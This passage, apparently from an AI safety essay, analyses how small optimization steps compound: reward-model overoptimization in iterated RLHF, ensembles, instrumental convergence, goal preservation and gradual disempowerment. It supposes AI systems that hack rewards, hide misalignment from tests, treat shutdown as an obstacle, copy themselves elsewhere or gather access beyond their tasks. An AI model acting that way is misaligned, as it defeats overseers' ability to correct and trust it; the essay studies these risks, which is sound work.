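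A laboratory experiment shows that selection can have a cumulative effect even when successive targets are opposites. In *Experimental Evolution of Evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey required populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between producing cellulose and not producing it. Lineages that failed to switch died out, and copies of successful ones replaced them. Cellulose production could not build up, because each round reversed the last. But one lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated up to 10,000 times as often as before, and these mutations turned production on and off. The ability to switch improved over successive rounds because every round selected for it, whether the target was to produce cellulose or to stop.

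## Language models trained against a reward model that is replaced each round

The Illinois breeders used the same proxy for more than a century, and most of the protein they gained was poor food, but developers of language models can change their proxy during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers that a language model wrote, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, known here as the policy, so that its answers score higher with the reward model. At first people also like the answers more, but after a while they usually like them less even as the score keeps rising. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) call this over-optimization in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

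Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated overoptimization as a case of Goodhart's law and measured it using a large "gold" reward model instead of paying people to judge every answer. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, and it could also score the policy at any point. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, the gold model had 6 billion parameters and the smaller ones had between 3 million and 3 billion. During training, the smaller model's score for the policy kept rising, while the gold model's score peaked and then fell.

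A common remedy is to work in rounds, in which developers collect new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, train a new reward model on them, and optimize the policy again. If we count each round as a step, its objective is that round's reward model. Developers hope that successive reward models will all favor what people want but have different errors, so that improvements accumulate over the rounds and errors don't.

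### Shared and private errors

Suppose that each round's reward model measures the true value of an answer plus two errors. One error is the same in every round, perhaps because the people who compare answers always prefer confident ones, or because every reward model starts from the same pretrained network. The other is private to the round and comes from such things as the particular answers people happened to compare. The score in round *t* is then:

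*M*ₜ = *G* + *S* + *P*ₜ

Here *G* is the true value, *S* is the shared error and *P*ₜ is the private error in round *t*. Suppose also that each part pushes the policy 1 unit per round, at right angles to the others, and that the private errors of different rounds are unrelated. The pushes add up as follows.

| Rounds | True value | Shared error | Private errors, new proxy each round | Private error, same proxy throughout |
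|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

If the proxy changes, the private errors grow only with √*n*, as in any random walk. The shared error grows as fast as the true value, whether or not the proxy changes. Even a weak shared error eventually outgrows the private ones, like the small shared component in the model of a hundred choices.

Whether this does any damage depends on how harmful the errors are as they grow. Slightly long answers do little harm, for example, but extremely long ones are useless. Suppose each unit of true value is worth 1 point and an error subtracts 0.05 points times the square of its accumulated size. If the reward models have only private errors, the expected total after *n* rounds is *n* − 0.05*n*, which keeps rising. If they have only a shared error, it is *n* − 0.05*n*², which peaks at 5 points after ten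 rounds and returns to zero after twenty. After the first round, the expected total is 0.95 in both cases.

The agreement between rounds, ρ, reflects both true value and shared error. If all three parts are equally strong, any two rounds have an agreement of 2/3, half from true value and half from shared error. Close agreement between successive reward models might therefore come from an error they share.

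Real rounds differ from this model in ways that could help. Each new reward model learns from answers that the last one encouraged. If people rate those answers poorly, the new reward model's error may be opposed to the old one's and cancel more of it than an unrelated error would. Developers can also restart from the original policy each round, so that the pushes don't add up in the policy.

### Four rounds with a simulated human judge

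Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested such choices on small models. Before the first round, they trained a 410-million-parameter model on example answers to get a base policy. The reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, and a "gold" model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgment. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared two of the latest policy's answers to each of 1,000 instructions. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model, always from the same initial network, and trained the policy for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They repeated nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

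They varied three parts of the procedure.

| Choice | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the new reward model | The latest 1,000 comparisons, all comparisons so far, or a fixed number sampled from every round | All comparisons so far worked best |
| Reward to optimize | The latest reward model, the mean or minimum score of all of them, or one model with their averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
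| Starting policy | The base policy, the last round's result, or a point between the last round's start and its result | The base policy was the most robust |

Over-optimization fell from round to round. In the first round, the average gold score dropped below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the base policy exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the base policy kept positive scores even at large divergences, whichever data the reward model had learned from. Pooling all the comparisons gave the highest scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats.

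Part of that advantage probably comes from having more data. The pooled set had grown to 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. Sampling from all the rounds but keeping the set at its original size did only slightly better than using the latest comparisons alone, so mixing rounds contributed little by itself. Wolf and colleagues also point to earlier evidence that reward models trained on more data are harder to over-optimize.

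The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained under every variant. Part of this was not visible in the average scores. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the reward model's and gold model's scores and found that they diverged again as the policy got far from the base policy. This happened in every round, but fastest in the first.

Four rounds are too few to tell whether the remaining gap would eventually close. Wolf and colleagues discuss a theorem under which repeated retraining converges on a stable reward model, one that would come out the same if developers retrained it on the answers it had encouraged. The theorem applies only if a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in the scores can make a very different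 policy optimal. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward models will converge.

In the successful runs, the policy restarts each round, so the fourth policy has trained only on the fourth round's reward, and the first three rounds affect it only through the data. Over the rounds, that data became a better description of the gold model's preferences, so these runs aren't a clean case of errors cancelling across rounds.

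The runs that carried the policy forward come closer to the model of shared and private errors, and they did badly. Wolf and colleagues compared two variants that sampled comparisons from all rounds but started from different policies. The one that restarted improved with each round. The one that continued from the last policy over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even with two further reward models trained partly on its answers.

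This doesn't prove that a shared error built up. Wolf and colleagues say the long training made the policy's answers less varied, and reinforcement learning has little to select from when a policy always gives nearly the same answer. If this explanation is right, an error in one round's reward model could do permanent damage even if no later reward model shared it.

The procedure penalized the policy for moving too far from where it started that round. A policy carried forward between rounds could therefore move a little further from the base policy each time, and it began the later rounds far from it. Similarly, limiting each choice in a chain of quantilizers does not put the same limit on the whole chain. Starting each round from a point between the previous round's start and its result worked better, and the average score improved steadily. But the runs with the worst over-optimization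 did not recover, and the final scores stayed below those of the policies that restarted.

The small models limit what we can conclude. Larger reward models improved the results, especially when the reward was the mean or minimum of all the reward models so far. With larger models, both methods came close to pooling the data by the fourth round. Larger policies may be better at finding errors, though Wolf and colleagues cite an earlier finding that policy size didn't change the shape of the over-optimization curve. The same gold model also judged every round. If it overrates something people dislike, all four rounds share the error, and the experiment counts it as true value.

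### Several reward models at once

Before this study, researchers had tried to cancel errors within a single round by combining several reward models. Coste and colleagues (2023) were optimistic about such ensembles after experiments that also used a gold model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used preferences from real people and found that ensembles reduce over-optimization but do not eliminate it.

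Researchers pretrained a network five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text it saw. They then trained each version five times to score answers, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Much of each model's error was not shared by the others, and this showed only under strong selection for high scores.

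Averaging the scores of several reward models helped somewhat. In one task, reward models were used to select among several candidate summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model then scored the selected summaries against those of the original policy. The selected summaries scored higher 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that had the same pretraining, and 90% with five that had been pretrained separately.

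The errors that survived in an ensemble of reward models were ones that all its members made. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against an ensemble, about half its answers came to contain lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, and reinforcement learning amplified that preference. In another task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

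Eisenstein and colleagues also checked their judge, a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the models it evaluated. It detected less of the damage than a separate language model prompted to compare the answers. The gold model in the four-round experiment may give scores that are too high for a similar reason, since every reward model there was trained on its labels.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can achieve. If *J* judges have errors of equal variance, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *c*, the ensemble is worth this many independent judges:

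*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*c*)

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, a hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of judges is worth more than two. The formula uses the same arithmetic as the summed push of a hundred choices, with judges in place of steps. Afrin and Shihab then consider someone who draws *K* answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. They prove an upper limit on how much the ensemble will overrate that answer because of errors that vary between answers, provided large errors are rare enough. The limit grows with √(log *K*), so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises it by about 73%. They extend the result to searches that learn from earlier scores, but only if large errors remain just as rare given everything the search has learned. A policy that has spent three rounds finding what reward models overrate may well violate that condition.

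Developers who watch for disagreement among the judges can detect private errors, which averaging already reduces, but not a shared one. If all the judges overrate flattery by the same amount, their scores are exactly what they would be if flattering answers were better, so no one can distinguish the two cases from the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that finding a shared error requires either outside evidence about quality or further assumptions. Even outside evidence can mislead, because random noise in a single standard of comparison looks like an error that all the judges share. Using two standards with independent errors, such as an exact checker and a judge from a different family of models, can remove this effect.

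More recent training runs show the same limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, published in January 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026)

 is also the name of the method, which trains a language model on evaluators' judgments of its solutions instead of on known correct answers. With several evaluators the reward rose more smoothly than with one. Late in training, though, the reward went on rising while the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell, just as it had with a single evaluator.

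### Random changes that are hard to reverse

An error that the reward models share pushes the policy in the same direction each round. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has argued that repeated modification can make AI systems misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend, even when the changes are random. Random changes can have a lasting effect if some are easier to make than to reverse, even though the steps of a simple random walk tend to cancel out. For example, a firm bankrupted by a run of random losses may not get the chance to recover them.

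A two-state model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a system goes through a series of modifications, such as rounds of training, none of which selects for misalignment. Each has a 1% chance of making an aligned system misaligned and a 10% chance of correcting a misaligned one. In the long run, the system is misaligned about 9% of the time. Now suppose a misaligned system behaves well whenever developers test it. They rarely find anything to correct, so the chance of correction falls to 0.1%, while the chance of becoming misaligned stays at 1%. The system is then misaligned about 91% of the time in the long run, and if it starts out aligned, it has about a 61% chance of being misaligned after 100 modifications.

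The imbalance could also arise because there are more ways to go wrong than right. If acceptable aims occupy a small region of a space with many dimensions, a random change is much more likely to lead out of that region than back into it.

Either version requires modifications strong enough to change a system's aims, and new aims that survive later modifications. There are reasons to doubt both requirements are met. Training isn't random, and it may keep pulling a system back toward the behaviour developers want, much as the toxicologist's trials kept correcting her dose. That would keep the chance of correction well above 0.1%. But training corrects only behaviour, so it wouldn't change an aim that produces the right behaviour during training. A random change also seems more likely to damage a system's abilities than to give it a workable new aim, and developers would notice the damage.

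The policies that Wolf and colleagues carried forward are some evidence that harm can outlast the reward model that caused it. They don't support the rest of the argument, because they just wrote worse answers, and the gold model gave those answers lower scores.

Developers can also test each modification and discard the bad ones. If they catch nine harmful changes in ten, the chance of going wrong falls to 0.1% per modification. If misaligned systems hide, the risk after 100 modifications drops from 61% to about 9%, although the long-run risk is still 50%. Going back to an earlier version that developers have good reason to trust would reduce the risk more, but the system would lose whatever it has learned since.

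Using the same tests every round removes the misaligned systems that testers can recognize and leaves the ones they can't, so over many rounds it selects for misalignment that passes the tests. This can happen even if the modifications are entirely random, because the same standard always decides which of them survive. Changing the tests from round to round would help against blind spots specific to one test, but not against a blind spot that all the tests share.

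## Different goals that call for the same means

Goals with nothing else in common may still call for the same means. An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to paint flags on the moon would both do better with more money and time, and neither could make progress after being switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea instrumental convergence. His list of means that help with most goals includes staying in operation, keeping the same goal, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring technology and resources.

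Instrumental convergence is the strongest argument that mild steps can compound without a consistent objective. If Bostrom is right that different goals often call for the same means, the steps could have completely unrelated objectives and still push in the same direction. The logic circuits evolved well under goals with common sub-goals, but researchers had designed those goals to overlap. Under instrumental convergence, goals would overlap even if nobody had designed them to.

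### A fork with more on one side

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into theorems about agents that move through a network of states. Suppose, for example, that an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to one end state, and the right branch leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any of three others. The agent stays for good in whichever end state it enters, and it wants to be in the one it values most. If we draw the four values at random from the same distribution, each end state has a one in four chance of having the highest, so the right branch is best three times in four.

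The argument also works without random draws. Any four different values, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, and the largest is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, if one branch contains a copy of everything the other offers, at least as many rearrangements of any goal favour the larger branch as the smaller one.

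They define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over possible goals. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 0.75 and a single one averages 0.5, so the junction gives the agent more power than the left end state. Shutdown is often a single end state that the agent can't leave. For most goals, an agent that cares only about the long run does better by avoiding it. Such an agent would also avoid dying in the video game Pac-Man under most scoring rules, including ones very unlike the usual score.

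Turner and colleagues acknowledge limits to their theorems. The theorems cover optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and they count every rearrangement of a goal equally, although developers don't pick goals at random. The action that gives more power also isn't always the best one. In one of their examples, one action leads to a place from which the agent can reach three end states, while another leads directly to a place from which it can reach two of those three. The first action gives more power but is best for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad separates the claim that some AI systems will seek power over people from the further claim that this will grow into the disempowerment of humanity, and the fork is at most evidence for the first claim.

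The steps here are also only mildly optimized. Suppose people ordinarily toss a coin at the fork and, if they go right, pick one of the three end states at random. The left end state then makes up half of ordinary behaviour, and each of the others a sixth. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 keeps only the best end state, because each end state makes up more than a tenth of ordinary behaviour. It therefore goes right three times in four, exactly like a maximizer. With *q* = 0.5, it goes right half the time on average, like the people it imitates. In this network, a choice must be very mild to remove the tendency to go right.

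Limited ability can even reverse the tendency. Turner and colleagues describe a branch with three end states, two of which an agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. An agent that hasn't found those actions has more usable options on the other branch, which has only two end states, both easy to reach.

### Twenty forks, each with a fresh goal

Suppose a system faces 20 such forks and draws a new goal at random for each. It scores +1 when it takes the branch that keeps more options open, and −1 otherwise. The average score per fork is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, so the expected total is 10. Each score has a variance of 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4, so the total has a variance of 15 and a standard deviation of about 3.9. If the system chose branches by coin toss instead, the total would average zero and reach 10 or more only about 2% of the time. Over 100 forks, the expected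 total with random goals is 50, which coin tosses would reach about once in 3.5 million tries.

The 20 goals are unrelated, but they agree on which branch to favour, and those choices add up. The scores of any two steps have an average product of 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. This is the value of ρ calculated from the choices, and it is well above the threshold of about 1/20 for a run of this length. Calculating ρ from the goals themselves would give 0, which would wrongly suggest a random walk.

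This is the clearest case so far of unrelated objectives producing a steady push. But it assumes that each step looks beyond the fork, and that the score stands for something one step can pass on to the next.

### What one step leaves to the next

Turner and colleagues point out that an agent that gives the future no weight cares only about the next state, so it has no reason to prefer a junction to an end state. If every state's value is drawn from the same distribution, the first state on the left and the first state on the right are equally likely to be the better one, and twenty such choices have an expected total of zero.

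But not every step needs to look ahead. If one step in ten does and the rest are short-sighted, the average score per fork falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Over 20 forks, the expected total is 1 with a standard deviation of 4.5, so nobody would notice the effect. The expected total matches the standard deviation after about 400 forks, then grows larger than it.

The second assumption is more doubtful. Adding up the scores assumes that options kept open at one fork are still open at the next, but an agent closes options when it uses them to get what it wants. If one month's manager saves money to buy better lighting and the next month's manager wants new carpets, the savings may be spent on carpets. Suppose each step adds half a unit to a store on average, but pursuing each new goal uses up a fifth of what is there. The store then levels off at about 2.5 units, whether there are 20 steps or 2,000.

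Some means last longer because using them doesn't use them up. An assistant that gets a different assignment every week might finish each one sooner by asking for access to one more set of files. If nobody withdraws that access, the assistant can use 20 sets of files after 20 weeks, although no assignment required more than one. How much steps with unrelated goals add up through their means therefore depends heavily on what those means are and whether anyone takes them back between steps.

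A chooser that expects its goal to change also has less reason to save. Suppose one unit saved now will be worth 1.5 units at the next step. A chooser that is certain to keep its goal will save. If there is a probability *p* that a new goal will replace the old one, the saved unit is worth only 1.5 × (1 − *p*) to the chooser, so it saves only if *p* is below one third. With a new goal at every fork, *p* is 1, so no step would save anything for later steps. They would inherit only what earlier steps happened to leave behind, such as the access to files.

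### Whether an agent would protect its goal

All this assumes that the chooser can't prevent its goal from being replaced. If it could, and had reason to, it would keep its goal, and the objectives in the sequence would stop varying. Bostrom's list includes keeping the same goal, so criticisms of the list bear on whether the chooser would have that reason.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the list by giving an imaginary superintelligence random desires. Each complete way the world could go gets a random value, independent of the others and with the same average. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are. A series of such choices, each with new desires, would be a random walk, as it was for the short-sighted agent at the forks. One reply is that isolated choices are the wrong place to look for instrumental convergence,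 since gathering means helps only if there is a later choice in which to use them.

Gallow does find biases when the agent has later choices to make. In one game, the agent is offered a different prize each day and can either wait or take it, which ends the game. If there are ten prizes and it knows them all in advance, the first is its favourite only one time in ten, so it usually waits. In another case, the agent can keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. It may care about the change of desires as well as the prize, so there are three possible outcomes, two of which involve keeping its desires. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two times in three.

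Gallow nevertheless calls the convergence thesis mostly false, because a preference for more choices isn't a preference for survival or resources. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing opens up more possible courses of action. Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help with most goals, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes time and usually fails.

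These objections limit what anyone can infer without looking at the situation. Games in which risking death brings more choices are presumably rare, but Gallow's point is that somebody has to check such claims about the world. His other main objection, that being more likely to choose something isn't the same as being likely to choose it, matters a great deal for a single decision but has less force for a long sequence. If each step has a 51% chance of going one way and a 49% chance of going the other, and the steps add up, the expected total exceeds the typical scatter after 2,500 steps.

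Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue against the item on the list that Gallow found most plausible. They claim that an agent can give up its goal without being instrumentally irrational, because instrumental rationality requires only that it take suitable means to the goals it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, so she paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal. According to Southan and colleagues, she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time.

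A critic quoted in the discussion under *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a LessWrong post about the paper, replies that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping that goal is a necessary means to getting one. Southan answers that the wall goes unpainted only after Marian has stopped wanting it painted. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but denies that rationality requires the agent to keep it.

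Other commenters trace the dispute to two ways an agent might judge the future. If it judges the future by the goal it has today, it will resist changes that make that goal less likely to be achieved. If it judges each future moment by whatever goal it will have then, it would gladly switch to a goal that is easy to satisfy. The critic seems right about the first kind of agent, but we can't infer from instrumental rationality alone which kind developers will build. Southan says the argument isn't a prediction of what any agent will do, and he finds it plausible that AI systems will protect their goals for other reasons, such as how people train them.

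Varying the objective between mildly optimized steps is meant to keep them from adding up to strong optimization. A system that judges the future by its current goal and can block a replacement would defeat this safeguard. If developers replace the objective from outside and the system can't interfere, the safeguard still works, except that means gained in one step may remain available in later ones.

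### Many actors under competition

Firms, governments and households avoid several of these difficulties. Each can keep its aims for decades, so it has reason to look ahead and save. Their aims differ, and each takes its own steps. One actor's gain in money or power may be another's loss, so resources needn't build up across the group. But a change in how all of them get things done could build up.

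*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that such a change could end human control over society, even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system is hostile. The argument starts from the fact that firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This need gives ordinary people influence that doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill, since they can resign, strike, refuse an order or buy elsewhere.

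AI that can do people's work more cheaply weakens institutions' need for human cooperation. An insurer might replace its claims assessors to cut costs, a hospital might use AI to shorten its waiting list, and a ministry might use it to draft rules faster. None of them wants people in general to lose influence, but each replacement leaves fewer people whose cooperation the institution needs. The changes can also reinforce one another. A state that gets most of its revenue from automated firms depends less on taxing wages, so it has less reason to listen to wage earners, while the firms have more money to influence the state.

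*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and caused by many actors. In the pathway it describes, AI displaces people from jobs that pay enough to live on, and they can no longer afford basic needs.

Competition keeps the steps going in one direction. Suppose half of an industry's business goes to firms that have replaced their human assessors, and lower costs let that half grow 10% a year relative to the rest. After 20 years these firms have 87% of the business, even if no firm changes its methods or aims. The shift is faster if the remaining firms copy the successful ones. The calculation is the same whether the firms' owners care about profit, prestige or keeping the family name on the business.

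The common standard here is success in competition. For firms this mostly means lower costs and faster growth, and for states it also includes military strength. This standard determines which steps last, as the editor and the maize breeders did. But nobody chooses the standard in a competitive market, whereas an editor or a breeder can choose a different one next year. An agenda-setter must also know the participants' preferences, but competition doesn't require anyone to know them.

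Either competition or instrumental convergence alone can leave firms with different goals using the same means. Firms might all choose AI deliberately because money helps with whatever their owners want. Or they might choose their methods for unrelated reasons, even at random, and competition would still leave mostly those whose methods were cheap. Varying the owners' aims would do less to prevent the second outcome, because competition favors cheap methods whatever the aims are. If an outside standard such as low cost counts as a consistent objective, a society can have an objective that none of its members holds.

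### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Competition favours whatever customers and investors reward, which may not be replacing people with AI. If patients prefer human doctors and will pay for them, the clinics that keep doctors may be the ones that grow. With the same 10% advantage, those clinics would have 87% of the business after 20 years. Competition can also push in different directions in different industries, which would lower the agreement between steps across the economy. The argument therefore holds only if AI becomes better value than people at most kinds of work, including work where buyers now prefer a person. It also depends on customers having enough money for their preferences to count, which becomes less certain if many have lost their incomes.

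A different objection accepts that AI will replace much human labour but denies that people will lose their influence as a result. They could still vote, own shares and bring lawsuits. Retired people, for example, do little paid work but still have power. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that retired people live in states that still depend on workers, and that rights are less secure when those who must respect them have nothing to lose by ignoring them. Nobody has observed an advanced economy that doesn't need human labour, so this part of the argument rests on reasoning and comparisons, such as with states that live on oil revenue and often give their citizens little say.

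People may also react before the process has gone far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Widespread unemployment could bring strikes, new taxes or bans, any of which might interrupt that progress. A slow process leaves more time for such reactions than a sudden takeover would. But people lose bargaining power as the process goes on, so if they wait until the harm is obvious, they may no longer be able to enforce their response.

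Governments already change what competition rewards. For example, a law that required every insurer to have a person approve each rejected claim would remove the cost advantage of firms that had stopped using people for this. But foreign insurers could still undercut domestic ones unless the law also covered foreign firms selling to domestic customers. States face a similar problem if one that limits AI falls behind a rival that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination as well as regulation because an actor that keeps using people when others don't puts itself at a disadvantage.

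## Whether long tasks need a lasting goal, and an experiment with training one step at a time

Competition can keep an industry moving in one direction even when its firms have different goals. An AI agent working alone on a six-month project has no competition to eliminate its bad steps, so something else has to keep its steps moving in one direction. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this requires the agent to have a goal of its own.

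### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that long tasks more or less do need a lasting goal. At the time, people were pointing out that language models didn't seem to want much and asking when those who had predicted goal-driven agents would change their minds. Soares replied that the same models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that both observations reflected the same fact.

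His reason is that long tasks rarely go as planned. A system that chose a new target whenever it met an obstacle wouldn't reliably reach its original one, so a system that finishes such tasks probably keeps returning to the same target. Soares calls this "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, because it describes what a system does and makes no claim about its feelings or inner workings. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might start to say that one did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

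The coherence argument also predicts that capable agents will settle on lasting goals, but its reason, illustrated by money pumps, is that agents without them waste resources undoing their own steps. Soares relies instead on obstacles in the world, which no agent can avoid by refusing a trade.

He also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the lasting target needn't be the one developers trained for. Human evolution selected for leaving descendants, but it produced people who want good meals and admiring friends, and who invented contraception. An AI system might likewise do well at its assigned tasks because they happened to serve some other target. If developers then tried to shut it down, it would treat them as another obstacle.

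### Asking again at every step

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, disagreed in the comments. Suppose a model is good at answering the question "Which action would best achieve X?" Someone asks it, carries out the answer, describes what happened and asks again. This process keeps working toward X despite obstacles, but the model itself doesn't need to favour X, because the lasting goal is in the question and the model would answer just as well if the question were about Y.

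In this arrangement, the agreement between steps, ρ, depends on whoever writes the questions. A hundred questions about how to achieve X produce steps that all push toward X, but if every second question asks how to prevent X, the steps largely cancel, even though the same model answers every question.

Soares had argued elsewhere that nobody can get around the problem by asking an AI system for a complete plan in advance. For example, suppose a biologist runs 20 experiments, each with three possible results. A complete plan would need to cover about 3.5 billion sequences of results, while someone who decides after each result makes only 20 decisions. This is a good reason to doubt that a harmless adviser could provide a complete plan for a difficult project. It isn't an objection to Christiano's proposal, which asks for a new decision after each result.

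Christiano also pointed out that language models could already suggest ways around obstacles when asked. If that counts as wanting, models already wanted things in 2023, and Soares was wrong to say that they hardly did. Otherwise, a system might finish long tasks without wanting anything. Christiano accused Soares's defenders of switching between two senses of "want". He said they had shown that a system which achieves a long task by definition "wants" to achieve it, but they needed to show that it would undermine tests and safety measures.

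One reply was to consider the model and its prompting loop as a single system. The model alone may have no lasting target, but the combined system steers toward one, and it is the combined system that acts on the world. Developers also have a reason to give the loop more to do, because a loop that handles obstacles by itself is faster than one that waits for a person. Over time, people might therefore build a dangerous optimizer without ever training a network that has goals.

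Both sides can be right, because only some risks depend on where the target is. If the target is in the question, people can change it by editing a sentence, and they can find out how the system behaves with other targets by asking about them. If the model has a target of its own, a new instruction doesn't change it, and the model may behave well in tests only because doing so serves that target. Arguments that AI systems will deceive their developers generally depend on the model having its own target. But an agent might commit fraud wherever its target is, either because it was told to raise profits or because its user wanted fraud.

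Shutdown is an intermediate case. If the operators are about to end the project, a capable adviser with no stake in X might correctly answer that the best way to achieve X is to copy the loop to another computer. If the loop carries out answers automatically, X becomes hard to remove, even though it is still written in a text file that anyone could read.

In Christiano's picture, the same network answers every question, so an effect that nobody asked for could also accumulate. If the network slightly favours plans that give it access to more files, its access would build up even if the questions alternated between X and Y, just as the small shared component does in the model of a hundred choices. A network could have this tendency without any long-term plan.

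Christiano expects more capable models to be more likely to want things. He thinks they would most likely want reward itself and things that regularly occurred alongside reward during training. But he connects this with getting high reward in many different situations, not with the length of the tasks.

In a later review of Soares's post, Steven Byrnes accepted the link between long tasks and wanting but thought it was already well known. He listed three ways the link might not lead to disaster. A system could also want to act with integrity, and that desire could outweigh the task when the two conflict. Its wanting could work in a way that never makes betrayal attractive. Or people could decline to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own, for instance by keeping a person in the loop.

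The two sides struggled to agree on what would settle the matter. One commenter gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels as good as a typical one from an American bookshop, and thought models about as tool-like as GPT-4 could probably do it. Others replied that nobody knew how to measure how "tool-like" a model is, which was the main point in dispute.

### What longer time horizons show

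Language models have since become much better at long tasks. The usual measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. In February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using.

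These tasks require steps that work together. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. An agent whose steps followed a random walk would hardly ever finish. The results are therefore strong evidence that many small choices by a language model can add up, and the 2023 observation that such models fail at anything long mostly no longer holds.

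These results don't show whether Soares or Christiano was right about wanting. METR gives the agent its target in the instructions, and a program keeps the agent running until it finishes or reaches a limit, so both men would expect a capable system to succeed. Researchers could distinguish the two views by replacing the target halfway through a task and checking whether the agent still works toward the old one, or by leaving the agent running with no target.

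An agent can complete longer tasks without getting better at overcoming obstacles. Suppose any mistake ruins a 100-step task. An agent that gets each step right 99.3% of the time will finish about half its attempts. If its error rate falls from 0.7% to 0.07%, it can finish 1,000 steps equally often without ever recovering from a setback. Soares's argument is about recovery, and METR's tasks test only some kinds of it. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out differences from real work that METR's own researchers listed. None of the tasks involves other agents, and few of them punish mistakes or require careful use of a scarce resource. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That seems too harsh if applied to whether steps can add up, but it is fair to say that these tasks contain fewer surprises than the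 world Soares had in mind.

Equal multiples on METR's scale also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing.

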